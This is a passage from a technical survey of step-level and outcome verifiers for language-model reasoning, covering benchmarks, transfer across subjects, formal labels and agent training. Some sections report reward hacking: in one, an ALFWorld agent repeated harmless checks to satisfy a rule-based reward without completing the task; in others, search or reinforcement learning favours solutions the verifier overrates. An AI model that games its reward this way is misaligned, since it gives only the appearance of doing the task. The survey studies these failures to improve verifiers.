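GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more lenient, accepting 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejecting only 37.9% of the invalid ones. When a rejection also had to agree with the experts' reasons, GPT-5.5's rejection rate fell to 55.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best F1 on this stricter measure, at 65.1.

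Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and 22% had structural flaws, such as incompleteness. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation. A better verifier therefore has to distinguish omissions that any mathematician could fill from ones that hide a false claim, rather than just be stricter or more lenient.

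These scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues looked for plausible but error-prone ones by keeping proofs on which repeated checks by one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, disagreed. They trained the same model on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs. Its F1 for simple verdicts on 94 held-out proofs rose from 61.5 to 79.1, and to 82.1 when a proof had to pass eight checks. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. Expert labels thus still improve verifiers at this level. However, the extra training proofs were for the benchmark's own problems, so the test shows that the verifier can handle new proofs, but not necessarily new problems.

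### How the solver's strength changes the result

These benchmarks usually pair harder problems with stronger solvers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied problem difficulty and solver strength separately. Fifteen general models solved 2,347 mathematics problems and judged one another's solutions. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate. The judges gave one verdict per solution, and the researchers checked it against the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

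The judges rejected correct solutions more often as problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that gets the wrong answer may reject a correct solution. In the hard group, 39.1% of the written checks for rejected correct solutions contained this kind of mistake.

The solver's strength mainly affected how accurately wrong solutions were judged. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the gap can't be explained by the solvers failing on different problems.

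Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers more often contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, which a judge can see in the written solution. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case and then reason consistently from there. Suppose a solver makes 50 slips, of which a verifier catches 90%, and overlooks 50 cases, of which the verifier catches 20%. The verifier catches 55 of the 100 errors. If a stronger solver makes only 5 slips and overlooks 30 cases, the verifier catches about 30% of the 35 errors. It catches the same share of each kind of error as before, but its overall rate falls because fewer of the errors are slips, which are easier to catch. It still misses fewer errors in total, about 25 instead of 45.

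Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the effect. If 1% of the answers in a key are wrong, about 1% of the solutions marked wrong for a solver with 50% accuracy are actually correct. For a solver with 95% accuracy, the share is about 16%. A judge that accepts these solutions is right but is scored as wrong. This could explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

The value of a verifier depends on the solver too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the share of accepted solutions that are right as

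precision = a · t / [a · t + (1 − a) · f],

where a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Take a solver with 40% accuracy and a verifier that accepts 90% of its right solutions and 32% of its wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 65%. If the solver is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its right solutions and 83% of its wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy only from 80% to 82%. In one of the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

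*Hard2Verify* reports the same pattern in frontier models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three solvers, with only four fully correct solutions out of 72. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions.

Being able to solve the problems helps a model judge solutions, but only up to a point. In mathematics tests by Zhou and colleagues, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with problem-solving ability on medium-difficulty problems. On hard problems, it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but the correlation between proof-writing ability and F1 was only 0.21. The best prover, GPT-5.5, accepted only 53%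 of the valid proofs.

All of this evidence comes from general models acting as judges. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025, not the Yang and colleagues who wrote about supervision beyond human ability) tested trained step verifiers on solutions from a different model. Two verifiers were trained on about a million steps from one Qwen model's solutions, one with rollout labels and the other with labels from a judge model. Each verifier then chose among 64 solutions per problem, written either by that Qwen model or by a Llama model fine-tuned on the same long traces as the Qwen model.

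| Solver | Rollout labels (%) | Judge labels (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.0 | 78.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama | 43.6 | 51.8 | 8.2 |

The judge's labels had a larger advantage on the unfamiliar solver. One likely reason is that the rollout labels recorded what the Qwen model could finish. When the Qwen and Llama models both used rollouts to label steps in 1,000 Qwen solutions, they agreed on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. The Llama model is also weaker, which may leave more room for a good verifier to help, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

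### Traces that correct themselves

Reasoning models often write long traces in which they try an idea, notice a mistake and go back. Suppose the solver of the marble problem cancels the digit 6, then writes that this isn't valid and divides 16 and 64 by 16 instead. Step three is still the first wrong step, but the solution now has a sound argument for its answer. Even if every step score were accurate, the product of the scores would be close to zero, although the last score would be high.

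*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains its verifier on the principle that one wrong step makes a solution wrong, and applies this principle only to reasoning without backtracking. For reasoning with backtracking, the paper proposes but has not yet tested an alternative in which each claim is a point in a graph, linked to the claims that support it. The solver could add, change or delete claims, and the verifier would check whether the current graph contains an error, so a mistake that the solver had withdrawn would no longer count.

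Yang and colleagues keep separate labels for each step and add two rules for steps after an error. They label a step wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, valid approach. In the marble example, the digit-cancelling is still labelled wrong and the correction is labelled right.

The team tested whether self-correction confuses existing verifiers by giving three of them two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other contained mistakes that the solver later corrected. The table shows how often each verifier judged a solution correct.

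| Verifier | No wrong steps (%) | Corrected mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 |

The team then had a reasoning model use the two rules to label 1.7 million samples, and trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on them. Using it to choose among 64 solutions per problem solved 81.6% of MATH500, compared with 77.8% for the next best verifier. On 800 solutions with labels for every step, the verifier's F1 was 82.8, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

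This F1 combines precision and recall for correct steps, unlike the F1 used in ProcessBench. The published figures imply that a verifier accepting every step would score about 76. The Qwen verifier therefore barely beat that baseline, while the new verifier beat it by about seven points. The new verifier also had two advantages. It had trained on solutions by the same model that wrote the test solutions, and a reasoning model had helped label both its training data and the test.

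Rollout labels also take more compute when traces are long. Labelling the million steps this way took about 23,000 hours of processor time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a judge to catch wrong steps that a completer later repairs. The judge checks the continuation for such repairs and doesn't count corrections of unrelated mistakes against the step.

Reasoning models may correct themselves less often than it appears from their traces. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that what they write after their first candidate answer mostly confirms that answer. A verifier that learned to treat phrases like "let me check" as a sign of improvement would therefore often reward text that corrects nothing. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), errors in the first step substantially worsened later reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Using a reward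 model to keep only good first steps cut the computation needed to generate solutions by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. Scoring early steps is therefore still worthwhile, even if the solver might later recover.

### Which changes the experiments separate

| Comparison | Difficulty | Solver | Style | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH levels (Sun and colleagues) | Changes | Same | Similar | – |
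| ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* | Changes | Changes | Changes | More open-ended problems, stricter grading |
| Three solvers within *Hard2Verify* | Similar | Changes | May change | – |
| Difficulty groups (Zhou and colleagues) | Changes | Same | Similar | Judge models only |
| Pairs of solvers (Zhou and colleagues) | Matched | Changes | Changes | Judge models only |
| Qwen and Llama solvers (Yang and colleagues) | Same | Changes | Similar | Llama solver is weaker |
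| Corrected mistakes (Yang and colleagues) | May change | May change | Changes | – |

For trained step verifiers, the effect of difficulty has been tested most cleanly, but only for the small change in difficulty from one part of MATH to another. There is good evidence that solver strength affects judge models. The effect of solution style has been the least well separated from the other two, because solvers probably make and correct more mistakes on harder problems. The 41-point fall between ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because solver strength, style and the strictness of the marking rule also change. The comparison doesn't cover self-correction either, because the researchers asked the solvers for finished, exam-style proofs.

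A direct test would have a weak and a strong solver each produce a finished proof and an unedited trace for every problem in a set, and would mark them all by the same rule. The *Hard2Verify* annotators averaged 90 minutes to mark a solution and 63 to review it. At that pace, marking and reviewing the 400 solutions from 100 problems would take about 1,000 hours, and unedited traces would probably take longer.

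## Transfer to other subjects and training on formally checked steps

Nearly all the verifiers described so far were trained and tested on mathematics. Legal arguments and a shopping agent's actions resemble MATH solutions much less than olympiad proofs do. Verifiers trained only on mathematics are of little use in many other subjects, but training on broader data helps, as does training on steps that a logic solver or proof checker has labelled.

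### Mathematics verifiers in law, biology and history

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of about 150 questions per subject. Each verifier scored the solutions, and those scores weighted the solutions' votes for an answer. The table shows the gain over an ordinary majority vote in percentage points.

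| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Math-Shepherd verifier | Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

With 150 questions, 0.3 points amounts to less than one question. The verifiers helped in subjects that use calculation and made almost no difference elsewhere. They did worse when they had to pick a single solution, and did not beat majority voting even in subjects close to mathematics.

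Zeng's team then made training data for all 14 subjects from 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 84,000 solutions. Llama-3.1-70B, the judge, was given the correct answers and looked for the first bad step in each solution. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of the dataset was labelled correctly. When they removed both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the judge's prompt, agreement on solutions that had been labelled sound fell from 83% to 7%. This method therefore also seems to need the correct answers.

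VersaPRM is a Llama verifier trained first on PRM800K and then on this data. It beat the mathematics verifiers in every subject. In law, the paper's main example, it gained 7.9% over majority voting, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen verifier.

To check that VersaPRM hadn't just adapted to the style of MMLU-Pro questions, the researchers trained two more verifiers on equal amounts of the new data, one using only mathematics questions and the other a random mix of subjects. The mixed data gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better results within it, so the variety of subjects helped. But every subject in the test was also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how VersaPRM would do in a subject it wasn't trained on.

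There is less evidence on program code. ThinkPRM outperforms conventional verifiers on programming questions, which suggests that verifiers do better in a new subject when they write out their checks.

### Four kinds of verifier compared

Zeng's team compared step verifiers with one another. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether outcome verifiers would do just as well. (This is not the Lee group that proposed contrastive labels.) They trained four kinds of verifier from the same starting models, using the VersaPRM data for the multi-subject tests.

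| Verifier | What it learns from | How it scores a solution | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, outcome | Whether the final answer is right | One number for the whole solution | 0.0005 |
| Scoring, step | A label for each step | The lowest step score | 0.0005 |
| Generative, outcome | Written checks whose verdict matches the final answer's label | Probability of "Yes" after a written check, averaged over ten checks | 0.0571 |
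| Generative, step | Written checks that match the step labels up to the first error | The same, but the check goes step by step and stops at the first error | 0.0306 |

In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, the results mostly agreed with earlier work. Among the scoring verifiers, the step version was better at choosing solutions than the outcome version. The generative verifiers did better still, and their outcome version slightly outperformed their step version.

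The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, where five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters wrote the solutions. The generative outcome verifier did best overall and did not fall notably behind in any subject. The two scoring verifiers did about as well as each other, and the generative step verifier did worst. Lee's team found the same pattern with two other starting models.

The researchers also tested these verifiers on new question sets without further training. The generative outcome verifier again did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat the scoring ones. The outcome version beat the step version on one solver's solutions and roughly matched it on another's.

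Training on one subject at a time instead of all 14 greatly reduced the accuracy of the scoring verifiers but had little effect on the generative ones. Generative verifiers can probably draw more on the knowledge of law or medicine already in their underlying models, so they need fewer examples. But they are slow. The outcome version takes more than 100 times as long per solution as a scoring verifier.

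### Why step verifiers did worse on long solutions

A step verifier that scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step can reject a sound solution because of one mistaken verdict. If it accepts each sound step 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it accepts 90% of sound solutions with 5 steps, 67% of those with 20 steps and 36% of those with 50. An outcome verifier gives one verdict per solution, regardless of length.

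Lee and colleagues formalise this intuition with theorems about the expected squared error in the logarithm of a verifier's score. The error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps for step verifiers, but stays below a fixed limit for outcome verifiers. Much of this contrast comes from the assumptions, which set a minimum average error per step, limit the correlation between errors at different steps, and restrict the variance of the outcome verifier's error. An outcome verifier that is less accurate on long solutions might not meet that last condition.

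In the experiments, step verifiers fell behind outcome verifiers as solutions got longer. The researchers also compared each subject's average solution length with the gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative step verifier, −0.06 for the scoring step verifier, and positive for both outcome verifiers (0.40 and 0.32). With 14 subjects, only the −0.61 correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance. Length may therefore explain why the generative step verifier did badly, but it does little to explain why the scoring step verifier lost its lead.

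Another part of the explanation concerns the 521 solutions in ProcessBench (15.3%) that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues call these "aha" solutions, suggesting that the solver noticed its mistake and recovered. Step verifiers usually rejected them, and larger step verifiers did so more often. Lee and colleagues count each rejection as an error because the answer was right. But some solvers may have reached the right answer by luck, and the Qwen team had used the same solutions to test whether verifiers detect the wrong step, a test in which rejecting them is correct.

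But outcome verifiers did much worse when the researchers replaced the earlier steps of these solutions with steps from other solutions, so they were not just recognising right answers. This supports what Uesato's team suspected, that outcome verifiers learn to check steps.

Step labels outside mathematics are also less reliable. Lee's team randomly flipped some of the PRM800K labels and found that the scoring step verifier was very sensitive to the errors, but the generative one was not. The generative step verifier's problem seems instead to be that it had to judge solutions longer than most of its training examples. A written check entered its training data only if its verdicts matched the step labels, and a check of a long solution has more chances to disagree with one of them. This filter left 94,000 checks, compared with 172,000 for the outcome version, and disproportionately removed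 checks of long solutions.

The generative step verifier gained less in subjects where the filter had changed the range of lengths more (a correlation of −0.63). But when the researchers improved the labels with another model and relaxed the filter, the mismatch in lengths hardly shrank and accuracy didn't improve. Because the mismatch remained, these changes didn't test whether it caused the smaller gains, though that explanation is plausible.

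### Why step verifiers did better with tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) found a clear advantage for step verifiers. Its benchmark has 485 questions that a model can answer only by using several tools in sequence, from a set of 11 that includes web search, a calculator, stock prices and Python. At each step the model writes a thought, chooses a tool and specifies the input. Human annotators marked each part as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones. The model then continued from the corrected version. This produced 1,731 step labels.

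The researchers also trained verifiers on synthetic data that a language model had labelled and rewritten. When the verifiers ranked attempts by an ordinary model, the step verifiers were 19% more accurate than the outcome verifiers at putting a correct attempt first. The advantage was 11% for attempts by a model fine-tuned on the task.

The results probably differ from those on MMLU-Pro partly because ToolComp solutions are short. They have only about 3.6 step labels per question, so errors have few chances to accumulate. Lee and colleagues recommend a scoring step verifier for short solutions with clean labels. Tool use may also make steps easier to judge. If a question asks for a share price on a certain day, a request for the wrong day is a visible mistake, and the tool's reply becomes part of the record. A step in a legal argument may depend on a rule that the verifier can check only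 from memory.

The ToolComp training data also contains corrected steps, which, unlike outcome labels, show a step verifier where an attempt went wrong and what would have been better. These differences could account for the conflicting results, but nobody seems to have varied them separately. An experiment that varied solution length and label noise on one set of tasks could show which difference matters most.

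General models often make mistakes when judging tool use. When Nath's team showed them a faulty step beside its human correction, OpenAI's o1-preview chose the correction 80% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Labels from a logic solver and a proof checker

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid most label error by training on problems whose steps a program can check exactly. In their method, FoVer, a language model writes solutions in a formal language. Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks the steps in logic problems. Isabelle, a proof checker, checks the steps in proofs that the answers to grade-school word problems are correct.

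Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and the task is to show C. A model first derives B from A and "A implies B". Z3 searches for a case in which both premises are true and B is false. It finds none, so the step is valid. The model then derives C from B and "A implies B". This time Z3 finds a counterexample, with A and B true and C false, and labels the step wrong. The model has used the wrong premise, but C does follow from the original premises, so a rollout label would probably miss the error.

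The dataset has 40,000 steps, split equally between logic and theorem proving, and half of the steps are wrong. Labelling them required no human markers, judge model or sampled continuations. Kamoi's team trained verifiers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them on ordinary problems written in natural language. The table shows the average accuracy when each verifier chose among seven solutions. The "untrained" columns show results for the same models used as verifiers without the formal training, and the "mathematics" columns show the best result for each task from existing verifiers trained mainly on mathematics.

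| Task | Llama, untrained | Llama, formal | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, formal | Qwen, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | – | 54.2 | 56.6 | – |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | – | 64.8 | 66.2 | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
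| Time slots, shuffled objects and word sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The formal training helped the Llama verifier most on tasks that resemble logic puzzles, but accuracy fell by two points on the broad knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro. The Qwen verifier improved less, and some of its gains are too small to distinguish from chance, since the larger benchmarks contributed only 250 questions each.

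The direct test gave stronger evidence. On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a verifier scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Training on formally checked steps raised this from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. The training proofs were only at grade-school level, but the improvement extended to the olympiad parts of the test.

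Training on either formal task alone, logic or theorem proving, improved the Llama verifier's average on five benchmarks, and 10,000 steps worked about as well as 40,000. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the skill carries over because labelling a step correct or incorrect is the same task whether the step is in symbols or English. *VeriBound* (2026) seeks a theoretical guarantee for this kind of transfer.

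Exact labels can also make a verifier too strict. In one MATH problem, the solver has to find a whole number between 4.2 and 49/9, and it rounds 49/9 to 5.44. The verifier lowers that step's score to 0.68, although the rounding can't affect the answer. This is a generalisation error because the training labels were correct for formal proofs, but the verifier applied their standard of precision where it wasn't needed.

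### Planning problems with five levels of reward

A solver such as Z3 can show that a step is valid, but a valid step may still be useless. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use planning problems, where a program can check both validity and usefulness. They write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies a starting state, a goal and when each action is allowed. The problems include the Tower of Hanoi, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and transport tasks with lifts and ferries.

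A planning program finds a shortest solution from the current state, and the system then samples various actions and gives each a reward:

| Kind of action | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 0 | Placing a large disc on a smaller one |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 | Pushing a box that must be moved elsewhere into a corner |
| Has to be undone | 0.5 | Moving a disc that must go straight back |
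| Allowed but not optimal | 0.75 | Taking a longer route |
| Optimal | 1 | Taking a step on a shortest route |

Templates turn the problem and its actions into natural language. The dataset has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 planning domains. Generating it required only CPUs and no sampling from language models. Pisano and Navigli report that adding the data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd substantially improved verifiers in mathematics and especially in other subjects.

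The rewards combine validity with progress, which other labelling methods tend to treat separately. The planner measures progress exactly, so the label doesn't depend on the ability of a completer or prover. But the five reward values are a design choice, and it isn't obvious that a dead end should score higher than an impossible action. The system also always moves to the next state by an optimal action, so the training data contains many bad steps but no examples of a solver continuing after one. Labels that stop at the first error have the same gap.

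### Checking an agent's actions by rule

If a program can check each step, a developer may not need to train a verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned step verifiers with checks based on the types of input and output that each operation declares. These checks need no step labels or model predictions, and they can establish for certain that a step has the right form. However, a step with the right form can still be incorrect, for example if it returns the wrong number where a number is required.

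Rules are harder to write for agents that act in an environment. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that such actions are not clearly right or wrong and should be judged by how close they bring the agent to its goal. For example, it may be sensible for an agent looking for a cup to open a cupboard that turns out to be empty, but opening it again may waste effort.

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Fan and colleagues who developed TIPS, tried a simple rule for scoring actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An action scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier action with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to keep looking around and checking what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule but didn't help with the task. After 60 training iterations, it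 succeeded in 11% of test episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

### Asking a general model about each step

Fan and colleagues propose an alternative, DM-PRM, which uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They gave the model the record of an episode and asked whether each step had made progress towards the goal. They did not train it for this task or give it step labels.

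If the model's probability for a step is p, the step earns a credit of

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in a group of attempts at the same task. With μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.20, a step with p = 0.45 gets +1.5 and one with p = 0.06 gets −0.45. The researchers multiply the credit by a weight and add it to the outcome-based advantage. This helps most early in training, when every attempt at a task may fail and the outcomes say nothing about which steps were useful. In the first iteration, that was true of 9 out of 16 tasks in ALFWorld and 14 out of 16 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

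The researchers added the credit to three methods for training a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO, the group-based method from *DeepSeekMath*, rewards only outcomes. GiGPO and GraphGPO also compare steps taken from the same state in different attempts. The table gives success rates with and without the credit.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms (%) | ALFWorld, new rooms (%) | WebShop (%) |
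|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO are large, but in WebShop the gains over the other two methods are smaller than the variation between training runs. About 91% of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training. When test goals were kept out of training, the credit raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%, based on one run with it and one without.

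Training on WebShop also showed that good step judgments can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the scoring model gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and searches 0.46. When the researchers compared all steps with one another, the agent learned to avoid buying, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three iterations. They solved this by comparing each step only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases.

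Fan and colleagues conclude that developers can ask a model for step credit instead of training one to provide it, and the evidence supports this for agent training on tasks like these. Scoring a full ALFWorld run cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the training time. DM-PRM weakens a main argument for small dedicated verifiers, which is that a judge model that writes out its reasoning costs tens to hundreds of times as much per solution.

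The method still needs human guidance. The ALFWorld question states which actions count as progress, such as opening a place that the agent hasn't searched, and the researchers chose the WebShop question from four versions. Nobody outside the company knows what Jev 1.13 was trained on, so it may have learned from similar tasks or step judgments. Fan's team also didn't compare it with a dedicated step verifier for agents. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained such verifiers on rollouts in ALFWorld, and the resulting 3-billion-parameter agents beat baselines that used GPT-4o.

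A dedicated verifier may still be necessary when errors are subtle. The comparison with a judge model on ProcessBench and three similar tests covered cost and speed, not accuracy. Noticing that an agent has returned to an empty cupboard is also much easier than finding a gap in a proof. The decision model sees the whole episode and is told whether it succeeded, information that a verifier guiding an agent during a task wouldn't have.

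## What happens when search or training pursues the verifier's score

Benchmarks measure a step verifier's accuracy on solutions that researchers chose in advance. Search and reinforcement learning instead select solutions by the verifier's own scores, so the wrong solutions that remain are those it scored too highly.

### Why the surviving solutions mislead

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what it accepts out of 1,000 solutions from solvers of different ability.

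| Solver's accuracy | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row, but when the solver is weak or the problem is hard, there are many more wrong solutions for the verifier to accept by mistake.

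A second verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes could check the 140 solutions accepted from the 5% solver. It would accept about 40 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, so 81% of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang group behind GPRM) reports a best-of-N test on MATH500. When the number of solutions per problem rose from 8 to 128, the share of problems with at least one right solution rose from 73.8% to 90.2%. But the share for which an ordinary step verifier with 3 billion parameters chose a right solution rose only from 54.2% to 54.6%.

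Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. If the 5% solver learns to write only solutions that the verifier accepts, in their original proportions, the acceptance rate rises from 14% to 100%, but accuracy rises only from 5% to 32%. From then on, its right and wrong solutions score the same, and it may drift towards whichever accepted solutions are easiest to write.

### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

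In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions. The solvers were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH. The verifiers were a step verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels and an outcome value model, which learns from final answers to predict whether a partial solution will succeed.

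Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions and were compared on coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. This comparison favours beam search, because in the main test it sampled eight candidates for every partial solution it kept and so generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution.

Guided search was clearly better than plain sampling when each produced a single finished solution. On GSM8K, it raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but plain sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling led by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. The table shows the change in coverage, in percentage points, when DeepSeekMath used guided search instead of plain sampling on MATH problems.

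| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
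| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the outcome value model, the loss at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty. Leaving level 4 problems out of training raises the loss at that level from 19.3 to 25.8 points. The step verifier's loss is larger at every level, but it peaks at level 4 and rises by only 2.3 points when those problems are left out, a difference of three problems out of about 130. Yu and colleagues also left these problems out of the solver's training, so the verifier may not have caused the whole change.

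To find the cause, they examined failed searches guided by the outcome value model. They continued each partial solution several times (16 times on MATH) and called it valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the verifier had at some point discarded every valid partial solution. This happened most often when few of the candidates were valid, as expected from the base-rate example. Sampling more candidates at each step without keeping more of them didn't help, and sometimes reduced coverage.

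When the researchers drew candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, they kept a valid one more often. The gain was at most 2 percentage points on GSM8K but reached 11.8 points on the unfamiliar level 4 problems. The researchers tested only individual selection steps, so it isn't clear how much a full search would gain.

Coverage matters most when something else can pick out the right solution, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests. A user who needs a single answer must choose among the 32 solutions, and plain sampling makes that choice harder by including more wrong ones. The verifiers were also small, and Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing Math-Shepherd labels limited the step verifier. Setlur and colleagues found that beam search with progress scores beat best-of-N, so a better verifier may avoid the problem at these sample sizes.

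### Small errors and random backtracking

Beam search can't recover a partial solution it has discarded. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that can backtrack, and shows mathematically why this helps when the verifier's scores are slightly wrong.

In one deliberately simple task, a model writes strings by choosing the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability. Any string containing *c* is a failure, and the aim is to produce all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s equally often. Suppose the verifier rules out *c* correctly but overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%. If each letter is chosen according to these scores, *a* appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters then has about two extra *a*'s on average, which is hard to notice. A string of 10,000 letters has about 240 extra, nearly five standard deviations above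 the intended average of 5,000.

Every string in this example still obeys the rule, so the error distorts the range of outputs without making any of them wrong. In another example, the score reflects only the steps before the latest one. A sampler that only moves forwards can't use this score to choose the next step, so it does no better than it would without a verifier. A sampler that can go back could still use it, because the score after the following step shows whether the earlier choice was good.

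Their algorithm, VGB, can either add a step or remove the latest one. Let V be the verifier's score, an estimate of the chance of success. The possible moves have these weights:

remove the latest step: V(current text)

add step a: p(a) × V(current text with a added)

Here p(a) is the base policy's probability of writing that step. VGB stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires, and otherwise picks a move in proportion to its weight. Suppose the current score is 0.20 and there are two equally likely next steps, with scores of 0.30 and 0.10. The weights are 0.20 for going back and 0.15 and 0.05 for going forward, so when VGB moves, it goes back half the time. If the next steps instead score 0.06 and 0.02, the forward weights are 0.03 and 0.01, and VGB goes back in 83% of its moves. VGB is therefore more likely to undo a step when later scores show that the current score was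 too high.

In the long run, VGB reaches each finished text with a frequency proportional to the base policy's probability of writing it times the text's final score. If the final scores are exact, bounded errors in earlier scores affect only how long VGB takes to reach these frequencies.

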